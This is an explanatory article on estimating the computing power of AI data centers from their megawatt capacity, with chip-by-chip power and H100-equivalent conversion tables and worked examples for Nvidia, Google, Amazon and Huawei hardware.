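# Estimating AI computing power from data-center megawatts when the chip mix is uncertain

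## What a megawatt figure does and does not say about computing power

The computing power of an AI data center is the rate at which all its chips together can do the arithmetic that AI systems run on. Owners seldom publish that rate. A site's electrical capacity is easier to estimate from outside, so analysts commonly start from megawatts (MW) and work toward computing power, but the result depends heavily on which chips they assume the site uses. According to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW for its computing equipment and the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or some 476 H100s per megawatt. If the same 170 MW powered Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the site would match about 206,000 H100s, or roughly 1,200 per megawatt, based on the per-chip figures in Epoch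 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Two sites with the same electrical capacity could therefore differ in computing power by a factor of about two and a half, although the Horinger figure is partly an inference about which chips Huawei had available.

### Chips, generations and the unit of computing power

An AI accelerator, or simply a chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Google (tensor processing units, or TPUs), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) design their own accelerators.

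One packaged device counts as one accelerator, even if the package contains two pieces of silicon. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" joins two GPUs to one CPU, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. According to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's guide to how it studies data centers, industry sources that report a number of "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean GPUs. Reading such a number as superchips would double the estimated GPU count. The GB200 figures in the comparison with Horinger are per GPU.

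A generation is a family of chips that share a design and a launch period. Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100) and Blackwell (the B200, GB200 and GB300). Later generations draw more electricity per chip. Counting each GPU's share of its server, Epoch AI uses 812.5 watts for an A100 and 1,944 watts for a GB300. Later generations also do more arithmetic per watt, so an estimate that starts from power depends heavily on the age of the chips.

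The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, and its format is the number of bits the computer uses to store it. Chips process shorter formats much faster, but with less precision. An H100 can do 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, about thirty times as many, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless the format is given.

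Data-sheet speeds are also easy to misread. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second in 8-bit and 1,979 trillion in 16-bit, but both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Most uses get half the listed speed. The H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity is therefore also 1,979 trillion, the same as its 16-bit speed with sparsity, so it is easy to confuse the two.

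To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each one's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

A GB200 rack is listed at 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Dividing by 72 GPUs, and then by two to remove the effect of sparsity, gives 5,000 trillion per GPU, or 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use them. Inference (running a finished model) is more likely to use a 4-bit format. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article on the Chinese chip stock, also uses Epoch AI's definition.

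Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead define the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, at 989 trillion operations a second, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. Their definition agrees with Epoch AI's 8-bit one for an H100 or a GB200, because both chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A chip that ran no faster in 8-bit would count as half as many H100e on Epoch AI's definition as on the treaty's. Both definitions leave out memory, which Scher and colleagues say matters in AI training, though less than raw speed.

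### From a chip's rating to a building's power

The power rating on a chip's data sheet is its thermal design power, or TDP. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines TDP as the most heat that the cooling system must be able to remove from the chip under any workload. Analysts usually treat it as the chip's maximum draw. The standard H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, but a data center needs more than that to run one, because the chip depends on a good deal of other equipment that also draws power.

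| Level | What it adds | Watts per H100 | H100s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | The chip alone | 700 | 1,429 |
| Server power | Ordinary processors, memory and links inside the server | 1,275 | 784 |
| IT power | Switches between servers, storage, management computers | 1,453 | 688 |
| Facility power | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 1,744 to 2,034 | 573 to 492 |

The server and IT power figures are Epoch AI's. IT power is the peak power of all the computing equipment in the data center. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying server power by 1.14, a factor it took from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 system and applies to every type of chip. The ratio of server power to chip power varies more. It is 1.82 for the H100 and 1.53 for the GB200. The GB200 ratio comes from a separate breakdown that Epoch AI published in December 2025, in which the GPUs account for only about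 40% of the whole facility's power.

The last step, from IT power to facility power, depends on the building. Engineers describe it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a whole site consumes over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling or losses. The relevant ratio for a capacity estimate is peak PUE, the site's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Peak PUE tends to be higher than PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. These two values produce the range in the bottom row of the table.

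Confusing average PUE with peak PUE can cause large errors in chip estimates. Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of American facilities serving AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024. If a site's peak PUE were 1.4, an analyst who divided its facility power by that average would overstate both its IT power and its number of chips by 22%.

A larger error comes from not knowing which power a figure refers to. Smith and colleagues note that "capacity" in the industry can mean the computing load that a facility can serve or the size of the grid connection that its owner requested. They estimate that data centers use only around half of their grid connections, because operators build in so much redundancy. Company announcements can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to judge whether that meant IT power or facility power.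 Epoch gave IT power a 90% chance, partly because the other reading would mean that OpenAI had surprisingly few chips. That argument is sensible, but it relies on a belief about the number of chips to interpret the power figure, so the figure is no longer independent evidence of that number.

### How outsiders get a power figure, and why they want one

A rack of modern accelerators draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cooling cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it outdoors to chillers or cooling towers that are visible in satellite images. To estimate IT power, Epoch AI counts these units and their fans, estimates how much heat each unit can reject, and divides the total by a factor that makes a small allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.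 At a Google building in Omaha, seven towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the permit documents list their number and size, although some of the largest sites install much less backup than their peak load. Companies also voluntarily publish figures in impact reports or social media posts.

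These methods work well together, but any one of them can be badly wrong on its own. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In general, it estimates that an IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the power is somewhat uncertain even before the chip mix is considered.

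Analysts estimate computing power because it limits what AI systems a company or country can train and run. These estimates could also matter for arms control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each member to submit, within 120 days, a register of the location, type and quantity of its AI chips in all but the smallest clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who survey eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect declarations like this to bring most existing chips under control, leaving detection to find any that stay hidden. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise distinguish between checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. A power-based estimate could help with both, by showing that a declared site has far more electricity than its listed chips need, or by indicating roughly how much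 computing power an undeclared building holds.

### Three quantities and two conversions

Much confusion about these estimates comes from sliding between power, the number of chips and total FLOP/s as if they were one thing. Two conversions connect them:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

total FLOP/s = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

Facility power must be divided by peak PUE before it goes into the first line. IT power per chip is the chip's share of the power for all the computing equipment, which is 1,453 watts for an H100, not the chip's TDP. If part of a site runs ordinary servers, their power must also be subtracted first.

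A site with 100 MW of IT power holds about 68,800 chips if they are all H100s, which is 68,800 H100e by definition. If they are all GB200s, at 2,090 watts each, the site holds only about 47,800 chips but has more computing power, at 121,000 H100e. For an analyst who cannot tell which chip the site contains, the highest possible chip count is 1.44 times the lowest, and the highest possible FLOP figure is 1.76 times the lowest.

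Uncertainty about the chip mix (the share of power going to each type of chip) can widen the FLOP range more or less than the count range, depending on the chips. The count depends only on how much power each chip draws, whereas total FLOP/s depends on performance per watt. For this pair, the FLOP range is wider, but not far wider, as chip-mix uncertainty is commonly claimed to make it. If one chip drew twice the power of another and was exactly twice as fast, confusing the two would put the count out by a factor of two and leave total FLOP/s unchanged.

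Rules of thumb that convert megawatts directly to H100e don't account for these differences. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10 MW facility with roughly 10,000 H100e and treat satellite detection as reliable above that size. On Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100e would need about 8 MW of IT power in GB200s, 14.5 MW in H100s and 21 MW at Horinger's ratio. Satellites detect cooling equipment, which scales with power. If 10 MW is the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, the computing power that fits below that limit grows with each more efficient generation of chips.

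### Capacity and use

Both conversions give installed peak capacity, which is what the chips could do if they all ran at once at their data-sheet speed. The power figures also assume that all the chips run at their maximum. Epoch AI added up maximum power ratings and overheads when it estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Actual consumption varies with the workload.

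Data centers can use much less power than their capacity. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models run at 80% of their maximum computing level on average over a year, and that servers answering users' requests will average only about 20% by 2030, since operators must build for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, although some industry experts told them it could be as much as 50%. If an idle server draws 20% and a busy one draws its full rating, a training server would average 84% of its rated power and a server answering requests 36%. Two sites with identical chips could therefore differ in annual electricity use by more than a factor of two.

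A yearly total of electricity use is therefore a poor substitute for peak power for estimating the number of chips. Even a good estimate of a site's capacity is an equally poor guide to how much training or inference took place there. Capacity does limit the amount of computing, and it changes more slowly than use. An owner can change how heavily it uses the chips from one day to the next, but adding capacity requires new equipment and often new power.

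## Putting different chips on one power and performance scale

Converting megawatts into chips and FLOP/s requires the speed and IT power of each type of chip, and IT power is harder to establish. Chipmakers publish speeds for most of their products but less about the power of complete servers, and they may not sell the switches and storage that also count toward IT power. Analysts therefore have to estimate IT power per chip, and reasonable methods can give estimates that differ by 20% for the same chip.

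### One row, worked in full

Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in 2020, makes a good first example because Nvidia published a power rating for the whole server. The calculation has five steps:

1. Server power per chip: Nvidia rates its standard A100 server at 6,500 watts. The server holds eight chips, so each accounts for 812.5 watts.
2. IT power per chip: multiplying by 1.14, to cover equipment outside the server, gives 926 watts.
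3. Chips per megawatt: 1,000,000 ÷ 926 = 1,080.
4. H100e per chip: the A100 peaks at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, and 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315.
5. H100e per megawatt: 1,080 × 0.315 = 340.

A megawatt of A100s therefore contains 57% more chips than a megawatt of H100s, but only half the computing power.

### The conversion table

The table below extends this calculation to other chips. All speeds are 8-bit peaks without sparsity. "About" marks rows where the power figure is a rough estimate.

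| Chip | IT power per chip (W) | Chips per MW | H100e per chip | H100e per MW | Where the power figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 | 1,080 | 0.32 | 340 | Server rating × 1.14 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 688 | 1.00 | 688 | Server rating × 1.14 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 1,110 | 900 | 0.15 | 135 | H100 server, adjusted for a lower chip rating |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 479 | 2.53 | 1,210 | Server power × 1.14 |
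| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 | 451 | 2.53 | 1,140 | Server power × 1.14 |
| Nvidia Rubin | over 2,216 | under 451 | 8.8 | under 4,000 | Assumed to exceed the GB300's |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 1,148 | 0.66 | 754 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Google TPUs, v5 and later | – | – | – | 1,009 | Epoch AI average for Google's fleet |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 730 | 1,370 | 0.32 | 440 | Half the 910C's |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,460 | 690 | 0.79 | 540 | Power of a 384-chip system |
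| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,780 | 560 | 0.51 | 285 | Projection for a planned building |

The A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 rows are the most reliable. A newer chip does not always have more 8-bit computing power per megawatt, even within Nvidia's range. Epoch AI counts 110,000 GB300s as 278,000 H100e, or 2.53 each, the same as for the GB200. The GB300 needs about 6% more power, so it has slightly less computing power per megawatt. Its advantages are in shorter number formats and larger memory, which this measure leaves out.

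For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the table has only bounds. Nvidia lists about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each GPU, or 8.8 H100e. If a Rubin needs at least as much power as a GB300, as the trend across generations suggests, a megawatt of Rubins provides less than about 4,000 H100e. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Multiplying the GB200's row by 5.4 would overstate Rubin's performance on this scale. The result, about 6,500 H100e per megawatt, would require each Rubin to run on roughly 1,350 watts, well below what a GB200 needs. Nvidia's claim presumably concerns a shorter number format or a particular workload.

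Amazon has not published power specifications for Trainium2. Epoch AI's figure of 871 watts equals a chip rating of 500 watts plus the overhead Epoch usually adds for non-Nvidia hardware, and Epoch puts the uncertainty in the resulting performance per megawatt at 15 to 20% in either direction. The Google row is an average over several TPU versions that differ a lot, so it can be used to convert megawatts into H100e but not into a number of chips. Google lists its TPU v7 at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.3 H100e, while the v5e was a small, cheap chip for inference.

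The Ascend rows are the least reliable. The 910C's power figure comes from Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis, the whole system needs about 559 kilowatts, including networking and storage. That is 1,456 watts per chip, almost the same as for an H100. The table assigns the 910B half as much power because it contains one logic die (the silicon that does the arithmetic) and the 910C contains two. This is a crude estimate, and the 910B's speed is also unclear. Epoch AI found ratings from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second for different variants, most commonly 320. Doubling those ratings for 8-bit gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

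The power figure for the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in late 2026, comes from a forecast. Epoch AI expects a new building at the Horinger site to add 135 MW and about 37,000 H100e in early 2028. The building can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch assumes 76% of that capacity will be in use. If the 135 MW is for those 76,000 chips, each needs about 1,780 watts. If it is enough for all 100,000, each needs 1,350 watts, and performance rises to about 375 H100e per megawatt.

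Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger today, 476 H100e per megawatt for a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs, falls between the table's values for those two chips. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because Epoch's estimate also relies on assumptions about chip efficiency.

### Choosing an overhead

An analyst who remembers to add an overhead to a chip's own rating can still go wrong by applying one chip's overhead to another.

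Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to an older dataset of GPU clusters, multiplies every chip's power rating by 1.82 to get IT power. Epoch took this multiplier from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server, which needs 10,200 watts for eight GPUs rated at 700 watts each. The multiplier was meant to cover network switches and storage, but the server's rating doesn't include equipment elsewhere in the data center. Epoch's current method adds that equipment separately, with the factor of 1.14, and uses different server power figures for different Nvidia chips.

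| | H100 | GB200 | GB200's lead in H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method: chip rating × 1.82 | 1,274 W | 2,184 W | 1.5 times |
| Current method: server power × 1.14 | 1,453 W | 2,090 W | 1.8 times |

The older method underestimates the H100's power and overestimates the GB200's. A GB200 server needs only 1.53 times its chips' rating, so a multiplier of 1.82 is too high even with switches and storage included. An analyst who used the older method to compare two sites with different chips would understate the difference between them. The current method is better for such comparisons because it starts from the actual server.

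For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power rating by 1.74, a factor taken from the GB200 rack, to cover the server and the equipment outside it. The equivalent factor for an H100 server is 2.08 (1.82 times 1.14). If Amazon's servers were more like the H100 server than the GB200 rack, a Trainium2 would need about 1,040 watts, and a megawatt of them would provide 632 H100e instead of 754. With the same change, the average for Google's TPUs would drop from 1,009 to about 850 H100e per megawatt.

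Epoch AI uses a different factor, 2.5, to estimate the power that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need. This factor includes cooling, so it converts a chip's rated power into facility power. For the H100 it gives 1,750 watts, which fits the low end of the facility range in the previous section. Someone who mistook this figure for IT power would count too few chips.

The factor of 1.14 is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.00 to 1.35, which gives 784 to 581 H100s per megawatt, or about 1,380 to 1,020 H100e per megawatt for the GB200. An error in the factor changes every row by the same proportion, and so preserves the ratios between chips, only if the true factor is the same for all of them. It probably differs slightly. For instance, the CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips with 6,912 optical transceivers, which use more power than the copper cables inside Nvidia's GB200 rack.

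Servers can also draw less power than their ratings. In one published set of measurements, an H100 server with its GPUs near full load during AI training peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its 10.2-kilowatt rating. With the usual multiplier of 1.14, that is about 1,200 watts per chip, or 835 H100s per megawatt, 21% more than in the table. The rating is still the right basis for converting capacity into chips if a cautious operator reserves the full rated power for every server. But an operator confident in its measurements can install more servers on the same supply. Outsiders seldom know which approach the operator took, so the table uses ratings and may understate the number of chips at some sites.

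In a May 2026 securities filing, SpaceX said its two Colossus sites together provide about 1.0 GW of "compute power", which allows a rough test of the Nvidia rows. According to Epoch AI, the sites by then held about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 250,000 Blackwells. If 140,000 of the Blackwells were GB200s and 110,000 were GB300s, the table implies 827 MW of IT power, so SpaceX's figure is about 21% higher. If SpaceX meant facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would explain the gap. If it meant IT power, the overhead factor outside the servers would have to be about 1.38, slightly above the top of Epoch's range. It's unclear from the filing which SpaceX meant, but the table isn't wildly wrong for a very large site.

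### How the performance measure changes the ranking

Every H100e figure so far depends on counting 8-bit operations. The next table compares performance per megawatt under other measures, with the H100 set to 1. If a chip has no hardware for a format, the table uses the chip's speed in the next longer floating-point format, which the chip would have to use instead.

| Chip | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit, integer or floating point | 8-bit floating point only | 4-bit floating point | Memory bandwidth |
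|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The 16-bit column uses BF16, a common format for AI training. Chips with a figure in both columns have the same H100e value in each, because they all run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The type of 8-bit format a chip supports matters much more. INT8 stores whole numbers, while FP8 stores floating-point numbers. The A100 and 910C have hardware for INT8 but not for FP8, so a developer who wanted to train in FP8 would have to run them in 16-bit at half the speed. The A100 would then count as 0.16 H100e and the 910C as 0.39.

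The 910C's INT8 speed is also partly a guess, because Huawei has not published one. Epoch AI assumes it is twice the chip's 16-bit rating of 780 to 800 trillion operations a second. This is plausible, since the 910B's INT8 rating is twice its 16-bit rating, but without the doubling, the 910C's computing power in the conversion table would be half as large.

This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in estimates of Huawei's output. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950 as Huawei's most powerful chip, at roughly half the performance of an H100. It also estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs, worth a total of 880,000 H100e. To reach that total, each 910C must count as 0.79 H100e, considerably more than a 950. Both claims can be right, because the 950 has FP8 hardware and the 910C gets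 its score from INT8. But ranking the two chips by H100e would put them in the wrong order for training.

Blackwell's advantage over older chips grows in 4-bit formats. IFP, an American think tank, also makes this point when comparing the B300 with Hopper chips. A B300 can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit floating-point operations a second, and the version in a GB300 rack can do about 10% more. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point hardware. On this measure, a megawatt of GB300s provides as much computing power as almost five megawatts of H100s, and the GB300 overtakes the GB200.

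US export controls rate chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length of the number format in bits. The result is the same for every format if halving the length exactly doubles the chip's speed. The GB300 more than doubles its speed from 8-bit to 4-bit, so its total processing performance is 3.8 times the H100's at its 4-bit rating and 2.5 times at its 8-bit rating. One analyst's count of "H100-equivalents" could therefore be about 50% higher than another's for the same GB300s, if the first used the export-control measure with the 4-bit rating and the second used 8-bit speed.

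The last column in the table shows memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. Bandwidth matters most in inference, which has two stages. A model first processes the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. It then generates the answer piece by piece ("decode"), which requires reading its parameters from memory over and over. The processing units are often idle during decode because data doesn't arrive fast enough, so a faster processor with the same memory may not produce text any faster.

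The chips are much closer together in memory bandwidth per megawatt. Per megawatt, the GB200 has 3.6 times the A100's 8-bit computing power but only 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between industries. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will be nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese-made memory in computing power, but 71 times in memory bandwidth.

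Neither number alone captures inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies that index to chip sales and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore less suited to estimating how many users or agents a site could serve, but it is still a sensible common unit for the rest of this subject because peak speeds are public for most chips and training depends heavily on them.

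### The H20, a chip that is both weak and strong

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, which at the time limited the processing speed of chips sold to China. It is a Hopper chip like the H100, but with most of the processing speed removed and better memory.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
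| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Chip rating | 400 W | 700 W |

Under Epoch AI's definition, an H20 equals 0.15 H100e, which is a reasonable guide to its value for training. But an H20 can read from memory about 20% faster than an H100, so a single H20 may match or beat an H100 in the decode stage of inference.

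The H20's IT power is less certain than its speed. The conversion table assumes that an H20 server differs from an H100 server only in its GPUs, so the other components draw the same power. Taking 300 watts off the H100's 1,275 leaves 975 watts, and multiplying by 1.14 gives about 1,110 watts. If the power of the other components instead shrank in proportion to the GPU's, the IT power would be 830 watts, and a megawatt would power about 1,200 H20s instead of 900. The first assumption seems more realistic because the H20 needs similar processors and network links, but a builder could choose a server that draws less power.

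Either way, a megawatt of H20s has only 135 to 180 H100e, less than any other row in the table, but it has 1.6 to 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a megawatt of H100s. An analyst who reported only an H20 site's H100e would understate how many people its models could serve, and one who reported only its chip count would greatly overstate its value for training.

Prices provide some evidence of which measure buyers care about. According to reports Epoch AI collected, an H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024, and Epoch puts the average H100 that year at about $28,000. Chinese customers were paying over 40% of the price of an H100 for 15% of its arithmetic performance. This suggests that they valued the memory, although they also had few legal alternatives. Large numbers of H20s went to China, so the choice of measure considerably affects estimates of Chinese computing power.

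### Comparing whole systems: CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72

Comparing complete systems avoids some of the guesswork about overheads, since the power figure already includes servers and much of the network. The best-known comparison is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. These are the figures in Tom's Hardware:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
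| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it is much bigger, filling 16 racks instead of one. Each 910C has about 31% of a GB200's 16-bit speed, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips. It exceeds Nvidia's system by more in power use than in speed, so it needs 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

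Other published versions of this gap are larger. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the original comparison from SemiAnalysis, gives it as 2.5 times in the text and 2.6 in the subtitle. Its speeds are about the same as those in Tom's Hardware, but it puts the power at 4.1 times the NVL72's instead of 3.9. Dividing 4.1 by a speed ratio of 1.67 gives 2.5. The higher power ratio also roughly accounts for its higher figures for power per unit of memory bandwidth (1.9 times, compared with 1.8 in Tom's Hardware) and memory capacity (1.2 times, compared with 1.1). The 2.6 would require a power ratio of about 4.3, so it may come from an earlier draft or from different rounding.

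The power ratios probably differ because of disagreement about how much equipment to count as part of the NVL72. If Huawei's system needs 559 kilowatts, a ratio of 4.1 implies about 136 kilowatts for Nvidia's, not 145. Epoch AI's server power of 1,833 watts per GPU gives 132 kilowatts for a rack, or 150 with Epoch's 14% for outside equipment. The efficiency gap ranges from 2.2 to 2.5 depending on which figure is used. The conversion table uses 150 kilowatts for the GB200 and Huawei's 559 kilowatts with nothing added, which puts the gap at the low end of that range. If the 559 kilowatts excludes equipment that Epoch's 14% would cover, the table slightly overstates the 910C's efficiency.

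All these figures describe 16-bit arithmetic, and the choice of number format matters more than the choice of power figure. In FP8, which the 910C lacks, the gap in Tom's Hardware's version would double to about 4.6 times. The gap in memory bandwidth is only 1.8 times. A statement that Huawei's chips are "2.3 times less efficient" is therefore incomplete without the number format.

Ratios like these are also easy to misstate. Tom's Hardware describes the CloudMatrix's speed as "166% higher" than the NVL72's, but the ratio in its own table is 1.7, which means about 67% higher.

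### Traps in data sheets and chip counts

Several of the likely errors are factors of exactly two, and they can multiply. Nvidia advertises the GB200 superchip at 40,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 20 H100e, eight times the correct value for one GPU. Three separate doublings are responsible:

- The superchip contains two GPUs, so the figure per GPU is 20,000 trillion.
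- That figure assumes sparsity. Without it, the GPU does 10,000 trillion operations a second.
- The operations are 4-bit, and the H100's figure is for 8-bit. In 8-bit, the GPU does 5,000 trillion, or 2.53 H100e.

Sparsity cancels out of the ratio between two chips' performance figures if both include it. The ratio is wrong if one figure is an advertised number that includes sparsity and the other comes from a table that already excludes it.

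A similar problem arises when a chip count is actually a count of dies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI interprets this as a count of dies, which means 3 million chips, since each packaged Blackwell GPU contains two dies. Anyone who multiplied 6 million by the GB200 row of the conversion table would get 12.5 GW of IT power and 15 million H100e, both twice the right amount. Performance per megawatt would still look normal because both totals are wrong by the same factor, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. The same error is possible with the 910C, which also has two dies.

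Chips with nearly the same name can have different speed ratings. GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% faster than the B200s and B300s that Nvidia sells on their own, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e, compared with 2.53 for a GPU in a GB200. The B200's server power may also differ, so it needs its own row if a site is known to use it.

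## From megawatts to a range of chip counts and a range of FLOP/s

An analyst who doesn't know which chip a site uses has to convert the site's power once for each plausible chip. This gives a range of chip counts and a range of FLOP/s, each expressed as the ratio of the highest value to the lowest.

### The formulas

In symbols, with P for the site's IT power and w for the IT power per chip (both in watts), and f for the peak performance per chip in H100e, the two conversions are:

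number of chips = P ÷ w

total H100e = P × f ÷ w

The total depends on the chip only through f ÷ w, its performance per watt, so an analyst can estimate a site's computing power without estimating how many chips it has. Epoch AI sometimes did this in its dataset of GPU clusters. When it knew a cluster's power but not its chips, it applied the performance per watt of the chips the owner was most likely using. For clusters planned several years ahead, whose chips don't exist yet, it assumed that performance per watt would keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year. Both methods give a reasonable central estimate, but neither gives a range.

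Many sites contain more than one type of chip. If a share s₁ of the power goes to one type, s₂ to another and so on, each type has its own slice of the power, and the slices add up:

number of chips = P × (s₁ ÷ w₁ + s₂ ÷ w₂ + …)

total H100e = P × (s₁ × f₁ ÷ w₁ + s₂ × f₂ ÷ w₂ + …)

The site's chips per megawatt and H100e per megawatt are averages of the figures for each chip, weighted by shares of power. For example, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's IT power at about 1,377 MW at the end of 2025, and assumed that 52% of it went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt. The rest went to Nvidia and Google chips, for which Epoch used 977 H100e per megawatt. The weighted average is 0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

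An average can't be higher than its highest component or lower than its lowest, so the extremes of both ranges come from sites with a single type of chip. There is no need to try mixtures to find them. However, a chip missing from the list of candidates could put the true value outside either range.

### A site with 100 MW

Suppose a site has exactly 100 MW of IT power and could contain A100s, GB200s or both. The table also includes H100s for comparison.

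| What the 100 MW powers | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only A100s | 108,000 | 34,000 |
| Only H100s | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| Only GB200s | 47,900 | 120,900 |
| A100s and GB200s, half the power each | 77,900 | 77,500 |

The highest chip count is 2.3 times the lowest (108,000 ÷ 47,900), and the highest computing power is 3.6 times the lowest (120,900 ÷ 34,000). The site with the most chips has the least computing power. For these chips, a high count at a given wattage is a sign of old hardware. Removing one GB200, which provides 2.53 H100e, frees enough electricity for 2.26 A100s, which together provide only 0.71 H100e.

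The mixed site in the last row averages almost exactly one H100e per chip, although it contains no H100s. Someone who saw only its chip count and total H100e might well conclude that it held 78,000 H100s. Knowing the site's power would correct this mistake, because 78,000 H100s would need 113 MW.

### When the FLOP range is the wider one

With two chips, two ratios determine which range is wider. Let W be the higher-power chip's IT power divided by the lower-power chip's, and let F be the same ratio for speed. The count range is W. The higher-power chip's performance per watt is F ÷ W times the other's, so the FLOP/s range is F ÷ W or W ÷ F, whichever is larger.

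If the higher-power chip is also the more efficient one, the FLOP range is wider when F ÷ W is greater than W, which means:

F > W²

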